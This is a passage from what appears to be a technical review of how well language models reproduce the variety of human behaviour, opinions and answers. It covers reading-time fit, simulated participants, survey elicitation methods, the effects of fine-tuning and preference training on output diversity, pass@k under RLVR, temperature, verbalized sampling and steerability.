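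Kuribayashi and colleagues' evidence against instruction tuning comes from comparing models at equal perplexity. Among base models, those that were worse at predicting text tended to fit reading times better. Tuning made LLaMA-2 and Falcon worse at predicting text, so their fit should have improved for that reason alone. It improved less than the trend among base models implied, or not at all, and in 32 of 34 cases the tuned models fit reading times less well than the trend predicted. The result therefore depends on whether a tuned model is compared with its own base model or with a base model of the same perplexity.

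Later work has focused on why stronger base models fit human reading times worse. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that the fit of most models peaked after about two billion training tokens, a tiny fraction of what current models are trained on. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) found the best fit in models that behave like n-gram models, which predict each word from only the few words before it. Chinese may be an exception, since *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) found that larger models mostly fitted Chinese reading times better, although the largest had only 1.4 billion parameters.

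These results contrast with those on Psych-201, where newer base models predict people better. A model that encodes far more knowledge than any reader has may assign high probability to words that surprise most people, but the same knowledge may help it follow an experiment. Researchers can also fine-tune models on reading times, as they can on human choices. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) takes this approach.

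### When the model makes its own choices

In all these tests, the model predicts one step at a time from a human participant's history. A model used as a simulated participant must instead continue from its own earlier choices, and predicting well in these tests does not guarantee that its simulated behaviour will look human.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple rule to show that a model can predict people's choices well without behaving like them. The rule repeats the previous choice with a fixed probability. Suppose a participant chooses between two gambling machines 100 times and switches once, after the better machine changes. With the probability set at 95 per cent, the rule has an NLL of about 0.08 nats per choice on this person, far better than a coin toss. But when the rule generates choices itself, it switches at random, regardless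 of winnings.

In principle, a model with a perfect likelihood score would also behave like people when it generates a whole session on its own. Its log loss would equal the entropy of human responses at every step, so the forward KL, which adds up over the steps, would be zero for the whole session. But nobody knows how close a model is to that limit, and even a gap of 0.05 nats per response adds up to 5 nats after 100 responses, which is enough to allow very different behaviour.

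Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a task in which one machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, with the rates swapping after 50 trials. The test data were choices simulated by a standard model of human learning. Centaur predicted these choices better than an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B did. But when the two models played the task themselves, Llama's response to the swap was closer to the learning model's, and in some runs Centaur never switched machines.

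Results conflict for another gambling task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported in 2025 that Centaur earned about as much as people in the same task and explored to a similar degree. The two studies compared different statistics, and a model can match people's average winnings without exploring more when more choices are left. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more favourable, saying that Centaur's simulated data are often hard to tell from human data.

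The Psych-201 comparison of base and post-trained models tested only how well they predict behaviour from human histories. Base models may lose their advantage when they generate whole sessions, since they can repeat themselves in long outputs. To find out, researchers would have to run both versions of each model through complete experiments and compare how often they switch, explore and make mistakes with how often people do.

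## Comparing the spread of answers with human opinions and preferences

Surveys provide the most direct test of whether a model's answers vary as a population's do. Everyone chooses from the same options, so the human answers can be summarised as the share of people who chose each one, such as 60 per cent "often", 30 per cent "sometimes" and 10 per cent "never". A researcher then obtains the model's share for each option and compares the two sets of shares using total variation, Wasserstein distance or the collision ratio. The model's shares are difficult to obtain because different methods give very different results.

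### Three ways to read a model's answers

Reading answer-token probabilities is the quickest method. The researcher ends the prompt where the model should give the letter of an option, reads the probability of each letter, and rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. One pass through the network gives exact shares, but the rescaling leaves out the probability of everything else the model might have written. If an assistant declines to answer 90 per cent of the time, the shares describe only the other 10 per cent.

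In repeated sampling, the researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts the answers. This works on closed models and includes refusals, but small samples make the estimated share of each answer noisy.

Researchers can also ask the model to state what percentage of a group would choose each option. This measures what the model can report about the group, whereas token probabilities and samples show how it answers as a single respondent. A model could answer "often" 95 per cent of the time and still correctly report that only 60 per cent of people would give that answer.

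Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used a biased coin to show that a model's measured distribution depends on how it is elicited. They gave a model the probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its token probabilities were far from the probability in the prompt, but its answers were much closer when it wrote 30 flips in a row or stated the percentage.

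Models were then asked for the opinions of groups such as Democrats or women. The table shows the average total variation distance between the models' answers and each group's real answers. A uniform guess had a distance of 0.363.

| Model | Answer-token probabilities | Thirty answers in one reply | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
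| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |

All three models did worse than the uniform guess when measured by token probabilities. Fitting a temperature cut GPT-4's distance to 0.273, so much of its error came from an overly sharp distribution, but Llama's distance only fell to 0.469. Writing thirty answers in one reply differs from repeated sampling because the model can see its earlier answers and balance them. Sampling noise may also explain some of the gap between the last two columns, since thirty draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

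Estimating a group's answer percentages accurately does not require much insight into the group. On two of the three datasets, people who guessed other people's answers scored 0.250 and GPT-4 scored 0.204. Meister and colleagues point out that people are poor at guessing the opinions of the opposing party. The models also produced stereotypes. When asked to answer as Democrats whether they would read a given book, they chose "very likely" 25 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for real Democrats. Showing the models real answer shares for five similar questions greatly reduced this error.

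Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, compared stated percentages with true repeated sampling on 92 survey questions. Their score is based on Wasserstein distance, and a perfect match scores 100. Averaged over five models, stated percentages scored 80.1 and repeated sampling scored 64.0, but they drew only five answers per question, at a temperature of 0.7. With five draws, a model that matched the 60/30/10 population exactly would average about 86, so sampling noise accounts for part of the shortfall.

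They also corrected the shares afterwards using a regression fitted to human answers on other questions, without changing the models. Both methods then scored about 85. Some of this gain may come from pulling extreme shares towards an even split, which would help even if the model had little information about the question.

Someone who wants an estimate of public opinion from a language model should usually ask it for percentages. But to find out how fine-tuning changed the model's own answers, a researcher needs token probabilities or samples, obtained in the same way before and after fine-tuning.

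### Option order, wording and survey weights

Models may favour an option because of its place in the list. Suppose a model gives the first option 95 per cent, the second 4 and the last 1, whatever they contain. Reversing the order changes the same three options' shares from 95/4/1 to 1/4/95. Averaging the two removes the effect of position and gives 48/4/48.

This average has a collision ratio of 1.00, although the model almost always gives the same answer for a given order. As with different prompts, researchers should measure variety separately for each order. The averaged shares are useful only for measuring distance, which is 0.38 here.

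Wording can also change a model's answers. Kambhatla and colleagues compared asking each question in five wordings with repeating one wording five times. The average scores were nearly identical, at 64.1 and 64.0, so rewording did not bring the answers closer to people's. Since survey respondents normally see one wording, it makes sense to use the survey's own text for the main test and paraphrases as a check.

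The human shares can also be skewed, because a survey may reach some kinds of people more easily than others. Suppose 70 per cent of respondents are over 50, but only half of the adult population is. If 80 per cent of the older group and 40 per cent of the younger group answer "often", the raw share is 68 per cent, but the share in the population is 60 per cent. Survey weights correct this by counting each younger respondent more heavily. *SimBench* applies weights where they are available, while Skobelev and colleagues use raw counts, so their results describe the respondents and not necessarily the wider population.

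### Does instruction tuning help or hurt?

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023), an early study, used token probabilities to measure how models answered Pew Research Center questions. It found that some models trained with human feedback leaned to the left, and that asking a model to answer as a member of a group did not make its answers match that group's. The models it tested are now several generations old. The later comparison of methods also suggests that token probabilities understated what such models could report about public opinion, though they remain a fair measure of how the models would answer.

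*SimBench* tested 45 models in 2025 on 20 datasets, which range from opinion polls to moral dilemmas. Its score compares the model's total variation with that of a uniform guess, $u$:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}(p,q)}{\mathrm{TV}(p,u)}\right)$$

A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. If people's answers split 60/30/10 across three options and a model's split 95/4/1, the model scores −31. (In practice, the benchmark averages the denominator over each dataset.) The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41.

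The effect of instruction tuning depended on how much people disagreed. Across 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed, and lowered it on the most divisive questions. The effect switched from positive to negative at an entropy of about 0.8 of the maximum. The 60/30/10 distribution has an entropy of 0.82 of the maximum, close to where tuning made no difference.

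This result is seriously confounded because *SimBench* took the base models' answer distributions from token probabilities but the tuned models' from percentages they stated. When it used token probabilities for tuned models too, every one it tested did worse, and many scored far below zero. The main comparison therefore shows how each kind of model performs with the best available method, not how tuning changes a model's own answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled answers from both kinds and found that the post-trained versions were further from Americans' answers.

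Base models may also do well on divisive questions just because they spread their probability evenly across the answers, regardless of the question. If people split 34/33/33, a model that does this almost exactly matches the human distribution.

*SimBench* also divides the average effect of tuning, a gain of 4.7 points, into a loss of 1.7 from lower entropy and a gain of 6.5 from everything else, which it attributes to better instruction-following. But "everything else" includes the switch to stated percentages. The published scores for OLMo 2 allow a closer look at individual training stages:

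| OLMo 2 size | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

The last three columns all use stated percentages, so they can be compared with one another. DPO improved the scores of the two larger models, one of them by 30 points, and worsened the score of the smallest. A better score after DPO may mean only that the model became better at estimating percentages.

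Centaur, the model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, provides a cleaner test because *SimBench* measured its answers in the same way as those of its base model, Llama 3.1 70B. Centaur scored 8.5, against 1.2 for the base model. A smaller version based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 14.5, against 4.1 for its base model. Both Centaur models did best on questions where people disagreed, the opposite of the pattern for instruction-tuned models.

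### Variety within and between people

A model can match a population's answer shares without matching how consistently each person answers. Suppose 60 per cent of people always answer "often", 30 per cent always answer "sometimes" and 10 per cent always answer "never". A model that draws each answer at random from the same distribution would, if asked twice, give the same answer both times only 46 per cent of the time.

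Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) looked for this difference in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, using two experiments with existing human data. In one, people chose the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, and later chose again. If everyone had the same associations and chose with some randomness, one person's two choices would differ as much as two people's choices do. Each person's two choices were closer together than different people's choices, so people's associations do differ.

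For each word, the diversity score is

$$d = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|w_s - b_s|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $S$ is the number of people, $w_s$ is the distance between person $s$'s two colours, and $b_s$ is the average distance between different people's colours. People averaged 15.8.

In the other experiment, people answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering model used their answers to estimate the probability that people had more than one concept of each thing. This probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians.

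Murthy and colleagues simulated groups of people with ten 7-billion-parameter models. They tried higher temperatures, descriptions of invented people, and irrelevant or scrambled text before the question. No model came close to human diversity, and the models with preference training were generally less diverse than their counterparts without it.

A lower score in an aligned model may mean less randomness, fewer differences between simulated people, or both, because randomness alone can raise the score. Suppose everyone associates a word with black half the time and white half the time, and the two colours are 100 units apart. A person's two choices then differ by either 0 or 100, while different people's choices differ by 50 on average. The score is $50/\sqrt{2} \approx 35$, more than twice the human average, even though everyone has the same associations.

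The model pairs also differ in more than preference training. The study compares the Mistral-based Zephyr model with Mistral's instruction-tuned model, but Zephyr was not built on that model and had its own SFT stage. In four of the five pairs, the preferences came from AI systems instead of people, so the study is better evidence about preference training in general than about RLHF.

### Why a fitted model can err in either direction

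Murthy and colleagues' results fit the common view that fine-tuning narrows a model's outputs. Skobelev and colleagues ask whether SFT on a population's answers must have this effect. They use the collision ratio $R$, which is the model's collision probability divided by the population's.

Imagine repeating the same fine-tuning many times with fresh samples of human answers. Let $q_i$ be the fitted model's probability for answer $i$, which varies between runs, and let $b_i$ be the difference between its average and the true share $p_i$. The average of $q_i^2$ equals the variance of $q_i$ plus $(p_i + b_i)^2$. Expanding the square and adding up the answers gives

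$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\left[\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(q_i) + \sum_i b_i^2 + 2\sum_i p_i b_i\right]$$

The variance and squared bias can only raise the ratio. The last term, target–bias alignment, is positive when the model assigns too much probability to common answers and negative when it assigns too little.

The table applies the formula to a population split 60/30/10 across three answers. In one case, two training runs produce splits of 95/4/1 and 45/36/19. In the other, every run produces an even split.

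| | Runs of 95/4/1 and 45/36/19 | Even split every time |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | +0.096 | 0 |
| Squared bias | +0.020 | +0.127 |
| Target–bias alignment | +0.060 | −0.253 |
| Total gap in collision probability | +0.176 | −0.127 |
| Average collision ratio | 1.38 | 0.72 |

More than half of the gap in the first case comes from variance. Each run overfits its sample, so individual models' answers are too uniform or too varied even when the average across runs is nearly right.

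To measure the three terms, Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. Models that started from random weights were too varied at the smallest sample size and too uniform at most larger ones. Models that started with a strong preference for common tokens had an average collision ratio of about 4.5 with 500 training sequences, mainly because of variance between runs. The alignment term was negative at that sample size, so the starting preference did not determine its sign.

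### Fine-tuning on survey answers and human code

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on three surveys: the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies, and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group, and the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters with the group's real answers. They also fine-tuned the models on programs people had submitted to coding contests.

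For code, the similarity of two programs is based on the number of edits needed to turn one syntax tree into the other. The table shows the median collision ratios before and after fine-tuning. The survey columns are all from before fine-tuning.

| Model | General Social Survey | Election Studies | World Values Survey | Code, before | Code, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.05 | 2.42 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
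| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.53 | 2.92 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 1.77 | 2.02 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

After training on all the survey data, every median ratio was between 0.99 and 1.02. About 3,000 answers were enough to bring all the models within 10 per cent of the human level, but training on fewer could move a model further from it. Qwen3.5 2B started at almost exactly the right ratio on the General Social Survey, but a small amount of training raised it to 2.22 before more data brought it back down.

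The answers also became more accurate, with median total variation distance falling from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. Before training, even Qwen3.5 2B, which had nearly perfect collision ratios, had a distance of at least 0.32, so its answers varied by about the right amount but were often wrong.

These human targets included respondents whose answers the models had trained on. When the models were compared only with respondents who played no part in training or validation, the ratios were still only 1.03 to 1.08. The distances were larger, at 0.19 to 0.28, but many groups had only a handful of such respondents, and small samples differ from their population by chance. Five answers drawn at random from a population split 60/30/10 would differ from it by 0.23 on average. The models had also trained on the same questions, so the experiment shows that SFT can teach a model the spread of answers to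 questions it has trained on, but does not show that it can do the same for new questions.

The code results are less certain. The human programs had all passed the contest's tests, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of their variety may come from different mistakes. Before fine-tuning, only 13.5 per cent of Qwen3.5 4B's outputs were valid Python, possibly because it reasons before answering by default and the researchers cut off its outputs at 1,024 tokens. However, all four ratios moved closer to 1 when the comparison used the same problems before and after training.

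### When the KL bound stops helping

Skobelev and colleagues' theorem explains why enough training on human answers should correct the variety:

$$|C(q) - C(p)| \leq \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

A collision occurs when two independently sampled answers are the same. The KL divergence between two distributions over pairs of independent answers is twice the divergence for single answers. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to the square root of half the KL divergence, so the total variation between the pair distributions is at most the square root of the single-answer divergence. The difference in collision probability cannot exceed this total variation, so the same limit applies to it.

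No two probabilities can differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once the KL divergence reaches 1 nat. Long responses easily exceed this, since an average divergence of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens. Skobelev and colleagues did not estimate the total divergence for code, so the theorem does not explain the improvement they found there.

Even a small KL divergence allows a large collision ratio when human answers vary widely. If two people give the same answer only 0.1 per cent of the time, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats still allows the model's answers to match 10.1 per cent of the time, a collision ratio of 101.

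### Whose preferences?

The theorem compares a model with the distribution it is learning to copy, but preference training has a different target. Skobelev and colleagues separate the resulting gap into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(\hat\pi)] - C(p) = \big(\mathbb{E}[C(\hat\pi)] - C(\pi^*)\big) + \big(C(\pi^*) - C(p)\big)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the trained model and $\pi^*$ is the optimum of the preference objective. More data can shrink the first part, which is training error, but cannot remove the second, because the optimum may be more or less varied than the population.

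People's own answers to a question can also differ from the answers they want an assistant to give. Someone who supports a policy may still want an assistant to explain both sides. A survey of opinions is therefore the wrong reference for preference training unless the developer wants the model to answer as the public would.

Preference data record the judgements of particular raters, and there is more than one way to combine them. Slocum and colleagues cite an analysis that treats the reward model as a form of Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many alternatives voters rank below it. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 70 per cent, so B gets the highest reward although most raters prefer A. With a weak KL penalty, RLHF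 would then produce B nearly every time, which reflects neither the range of raters' first choices nor the first choice of the majority.

### Mirroring a population or serving its majority

Slocum and colleagues argue for proportional answers using an imagined survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. In it, 55 per cent of people favour a higher minimum wage, 20 per cent education and training, 15 per cent a universal basic income, and 10 per cent lower taxes on the wealthy. They argue that a model which gives the majority's answer 99 per cent of the time fails to represent everyone else and may strengthen already dominant views as more people get information from such models.

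Always giving the majority's answer is also defensible. If each user asks once and wants the answer they favour, a model that does this satisfies 55 per cent of them, while one that matches the survey satisfies only 37.5 per cent because it often gives users a policy other than the one they support. Following the majority also filters out careless ratings.

The comparison reverses when users can ask several times. With five answers from the proportional model, about 80 per cent of users see the answer they favour at least once, while the majority model still satisfies only 55 per cent. The other 45 per cent never see the answer they favour, and they can't learn from the model's replies that other answers exist.

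Whether a model's answers should match the spread of human opinion depends on the question and on how the model is used. Few people want an assistant to repeat common misconceptions, and a model that matched opinions about a minority group could repeat the public's prejudices. For contested questions, an assistant can describe several views in one reply, as Llama 2 Chat often did in Lake and colleagues' study. But a researcher who uses a model to simulate a survey needs it to give each answer as often as people do, even when the answer is wrong or unpleasant.

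### Keeping minority preferences in training

Soft Preference Learning, the training method from Slocum and colleagues, gives entropy its own coefficient $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a setting they highlight, a 60/40 preference would still become an 88/12 split in the model's answers if both answers started out equally likely, compared with 98/2 for ordinary DPO.

When Mistral 7B Instruct was trained with each method, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO at raised temperatures. This held for all nine combinations of three variety measures and three quality measures. On six of the nine, Soft Preference Learning also beat every alternative sampling method tested.

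The mathematics results show when variety is useful. The table gives the share of hard school problems from GSM8K that each model solved at least once. The new method used $\alpha = 0.11$, a setting close to ordinary DPO.

| Attempts | DPO | DPO at temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 16 | 16.9% | 16.4% | 16.3% |
| 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

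Ordinary DPO was slightly better with one attempt, but the more varied model was clearly better with 128. On problems of medium difficulty, DPO was still better after 128 attempts, at 85 per cent against 81. The more varied model's advantage on hard problems was less consistent when both methods used min-p sampling, which removes tokens much less likely than the most likely one.

Slocum and colleagues generated 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass test, and GPT-4o mini rated how strongly each response agreed with the statement. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the new method's responses were more spread out than those of ordinary DPO. DPO at a temperature of 1.4 had a similar spread, but its text was much less coherent. GPT-4o mini rated one nearly unreadable response as strong agreement, so part of the spread at high temperatures may be noise.

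The political test had no human population as a reference, so it shows that opinions became more varied but not that they came closer to the range of opinions people hold. To test that, researchers would need to ask questions with known human answers and compare how often each minority view appears before and after training.

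## Testing whether missing responses can still be obtained

A response may disappear from ordinary samples after fine-tuning for two reasons. Training may have changed the model's default behaviour (what it does when the prompt asks for no particular view or style), but users can still get the response by asking for it. Or training may have made the response so unlikely that no practical prompt or number of samples will produce it.

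The softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so saying that a model cannot produce a response can only mean that the response didn't appear in a given number of attempts with particular prompts and settings. If a response doesn't appear in $n$ independent samples, its probability could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 per cent confidence, which is 3 per cent after a hundred samples and 0.3 per cent after a thousand.

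### Drawing many samples

To estimate pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts, researchers draw $n$ responses to each problem, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the correct ones, $c$. They then average this quantity over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ responses that contain no correct one. With ten responses, two of them correct, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no correct response, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.78. The simpler estimate $1-(1-c/n)^k$, which uses the observed success rate, is too low on average. If the true success rate is 20 per cent, pass@5 is 0.67. Over many sets of ten responses, the formula above averages this value, while the simpler estimate averages 0.59. The formula can also estimate the chance that at least one of $k$ responses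 contains a minority opinion or an unusual plot, with $c$ as the number of observed responses that contain it.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained by RLVR, using the same prompts and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RLVR models did much better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on a 2024 competition exam at least once, and its RLVR version solved 19, all among those 23.

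The table follows one RLVR run on 821 competition problems that were not in its training set.

| Training steps | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on one attempt came in the first 150 steps, while most of the loss over 256 attempts came later. The early loss is too small to mean much. Yue and colleagues also tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and the models trained with three of them slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1 per cent. On an easier set of problems, all six trained models exceeded the base model at 256 attempts. Their claim that base models consistently do better with enough attempts is therefore stronger than these results support. Adding a small KL penalty left accuracy on one attempt about the same and made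 pass@128 much lower.

In contrast, a Qwen model trained with SFT on reasoning and solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, including some that the base model had not solved within the same limit.

One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts is more likely to reach some correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a stricter score in response, counting an attempt only if its answer is correct and another language model accepts its reasoning. It reports that flawed solutions had inflated the base models'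 pass@k, while the RLVR models still scored highly. The stricter score depends on how well the judging model detects flawed reasoning.

Limits on response length can also create or hide a crossover. Base models tend to write longer, less focused solutions, so a tight limit cuts off more of them before they reach an answer. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), the tightest of three limits cut off 30.6 per cent of the starting model's responses. To establish a crossover, the paper requires a paired comparison on the same problems in which the trained model is significantly ahead at some small $k$ and significantly behind at a larger one.

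A model can learn to solve new problems even when the total number it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some became solvable within 256 attempts while others stopped being solvable. Restricting updates to problems with no correct answer in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that losses concentrate on problems where correct answers are rare. If a correct approach appears in 2 per cent of attempts, a batch of eight will miss it 85 per cent of the time, and training may settle on a wrong approach first.

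*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens what a base model already does well, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its competence. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses large samples to locate that edge for each model and argues that training organised around it can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

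All of this evidence concerns verifiable rewards, not human feedback. RLHF could also remove acceptable answers because its reward model scores others slightly higher, but these experiments do not test that.

### Raising the temperature

If training only sharpened a distribution, sampling at a higher temperature can undo the change. Suppose a base model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and training squares these probabilities and rescales them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. If each answer is one token, sampling at a temperature of 2 restores the original probabilities exactly. For longer responses, recovery is only approximate because temperature acts on each token separately.

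Changing the temperature does not change how the options rank by probability. If training has moved "sometimes" from second place to third, no temperature will return it to second. At very high temperatures all tokens become nearly equally likely, so the missing answer becomes more likely, but so does nonsense. The risk of an unsuitable token also grows with the length of the text. If a higher temperature raises the chance of such a token from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per step, the chance that a 500-token response contains at least one rises from 5 to 39 per cent.

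Yue and colleagues tested whether lower entropy explained why RLVR models solved fewer problems than their base models over many attempts. They raised each RLVR model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's at a temperature of 0.6. On one set of competition problems, this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The RLVR models then solved slightly more problems but still fewer than the base models, so lower entropy accounts for only part of the gap. The base models did worse above a temperature of 1 because their text became less coherent.

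Temperature can also have very little effect on a short answer. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was asked repeatedly to name one destination for a flight from Indianapolis. Its answers concentrated on very few airports at temperatures of both 0.2 and 1, while its stated probabilities covered many more. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 only reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) between its sampled and stated distributions from 0.64 to 0.61.

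Another option at sampling time is to change the output format, but Karouzos and colleagues concluded that suppressing the reasoning text in Olmo 3 does not restore variety. They also cite a finding that temperature cannot recover variety lost in training. That fits the results above but is too strong as a general rule, because raising the temperature does reverse the change when training has only sharpened the distribution.

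### Asking for several answers at once

A model that gives nearly everyone the same joke may still be able to produce many others. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues ask for five responses in one reply, each with a stated probability. A variant asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10. They argue that training concentrates each prompt's output on its most typical reply. The most typical reply to "tell me a joke" is a single joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied list that resembles what the model learned in pre-training. The derivation assumes typicality bias in the preference data, but the prompt can work even if something else caused the narrowing.

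Verbalized Sampling raised embedding diversity on poems, stories and jokes to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct requests. The most direct test of recovery used poems and the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 checkpoints. The base model's diversity score was 45.4 per cent. With direct requests, the score was 20.8 per cent after SFT and 10.8 per cent after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30 per cent throughout. After DPO, Verbalized Sampling kept about 67 per cent of the base model's diversity, compared with 24 per cent for direct requests. Much of the variety that DPO seemed to remove could therefore still be obtained.

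People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One response per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list alone produced nearly all of the gain for jokes but made almost no difference for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that also asking for probabilities added little on questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers per question, a plain request for all the answers covered 93 per cent of the valid ones, and a request that included probabilities covered 87 per cent. For Llama 8B, the plain request covered 92 per cent and the request with probabilities covered 94 per cent. Tests of prompts that ask for probabilities therefore need a plain list request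 as a baseline.

The method works better with more capable models. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones and lost less quality. Asking for too many responses at once also lowered quality. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model often failed at the task. For 46 of 100 target distributions, every probability it listed was zero, and for 14 more it listed only outcomes that the target did not allow.

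The five responses in a list are not independent samples, so their variety doesn't show that the model's default output is varied. Someone who asks for one joke still gets the usual one. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models described a population's answers more accurately than they reproduced them through repeated sampling, and *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title.

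### Telling the model which view to take

Steerability is how well a model adopts a view or style when told to. An assistant may suggest recipes with meat by default but switch to vegan ones when it learns that the user is vegan. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training that changes a model's default responses also makes it less steerable.

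The researchers used about 3,000 multiple-choice questions on everyday decisions, grouped into six cultural-value dimensions. Each dimension has two opposite poles, such as individualism and collectivism, and each question offers one action for each pole. For example, one question offers a choice between planning a trip in detail and keeping the itinerary flexible. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each pole, giving twelve runs per setting. They applied SFT to Llama 3.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4, RLHF to Llama, and DPO to GPT-4.1 mini. They excluded all questions about work and family from training.

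Each checkpoint then took three tests on the held-out questions:

- **Default:** which action does the model choose when the prompt states no view?
- **Steerability:** does it choose the matching action when the prompt describes a pole and insists on it? A question counts only if the model follows both poles.
- **Recognition:** can it say which action matches a described pole, without having to adopt that pole? Again, both poles must be right.

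They also removed the options and asked for answers in the model's own words. A language model rated these answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1. A rating of 7 means full agreement with the trained pole in the second-to-last row and with the requested pole in the last row.

| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
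| Default matches the trained pole | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Own words, default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Own words, steered to each pole | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

After SFT, the model chose the trained pole's action on almost every question, even when prompted to do the opposite. The results were nearly the same on the work and family questions, so the model had learned a general preference. On most of the questions where steering failed, recognition also failed. On a smaller group of questions, the model identified the right action but did not choose it.

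To test the link, Dierking and colleagues trained the finished SFT models only on recognition questions. Steerability returned after a few updates, while the default mostly stayed at the trained pole. They acknowledge that this does not prove lost recognition caused lost steerability. The two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so practice on one may have helped with the other.

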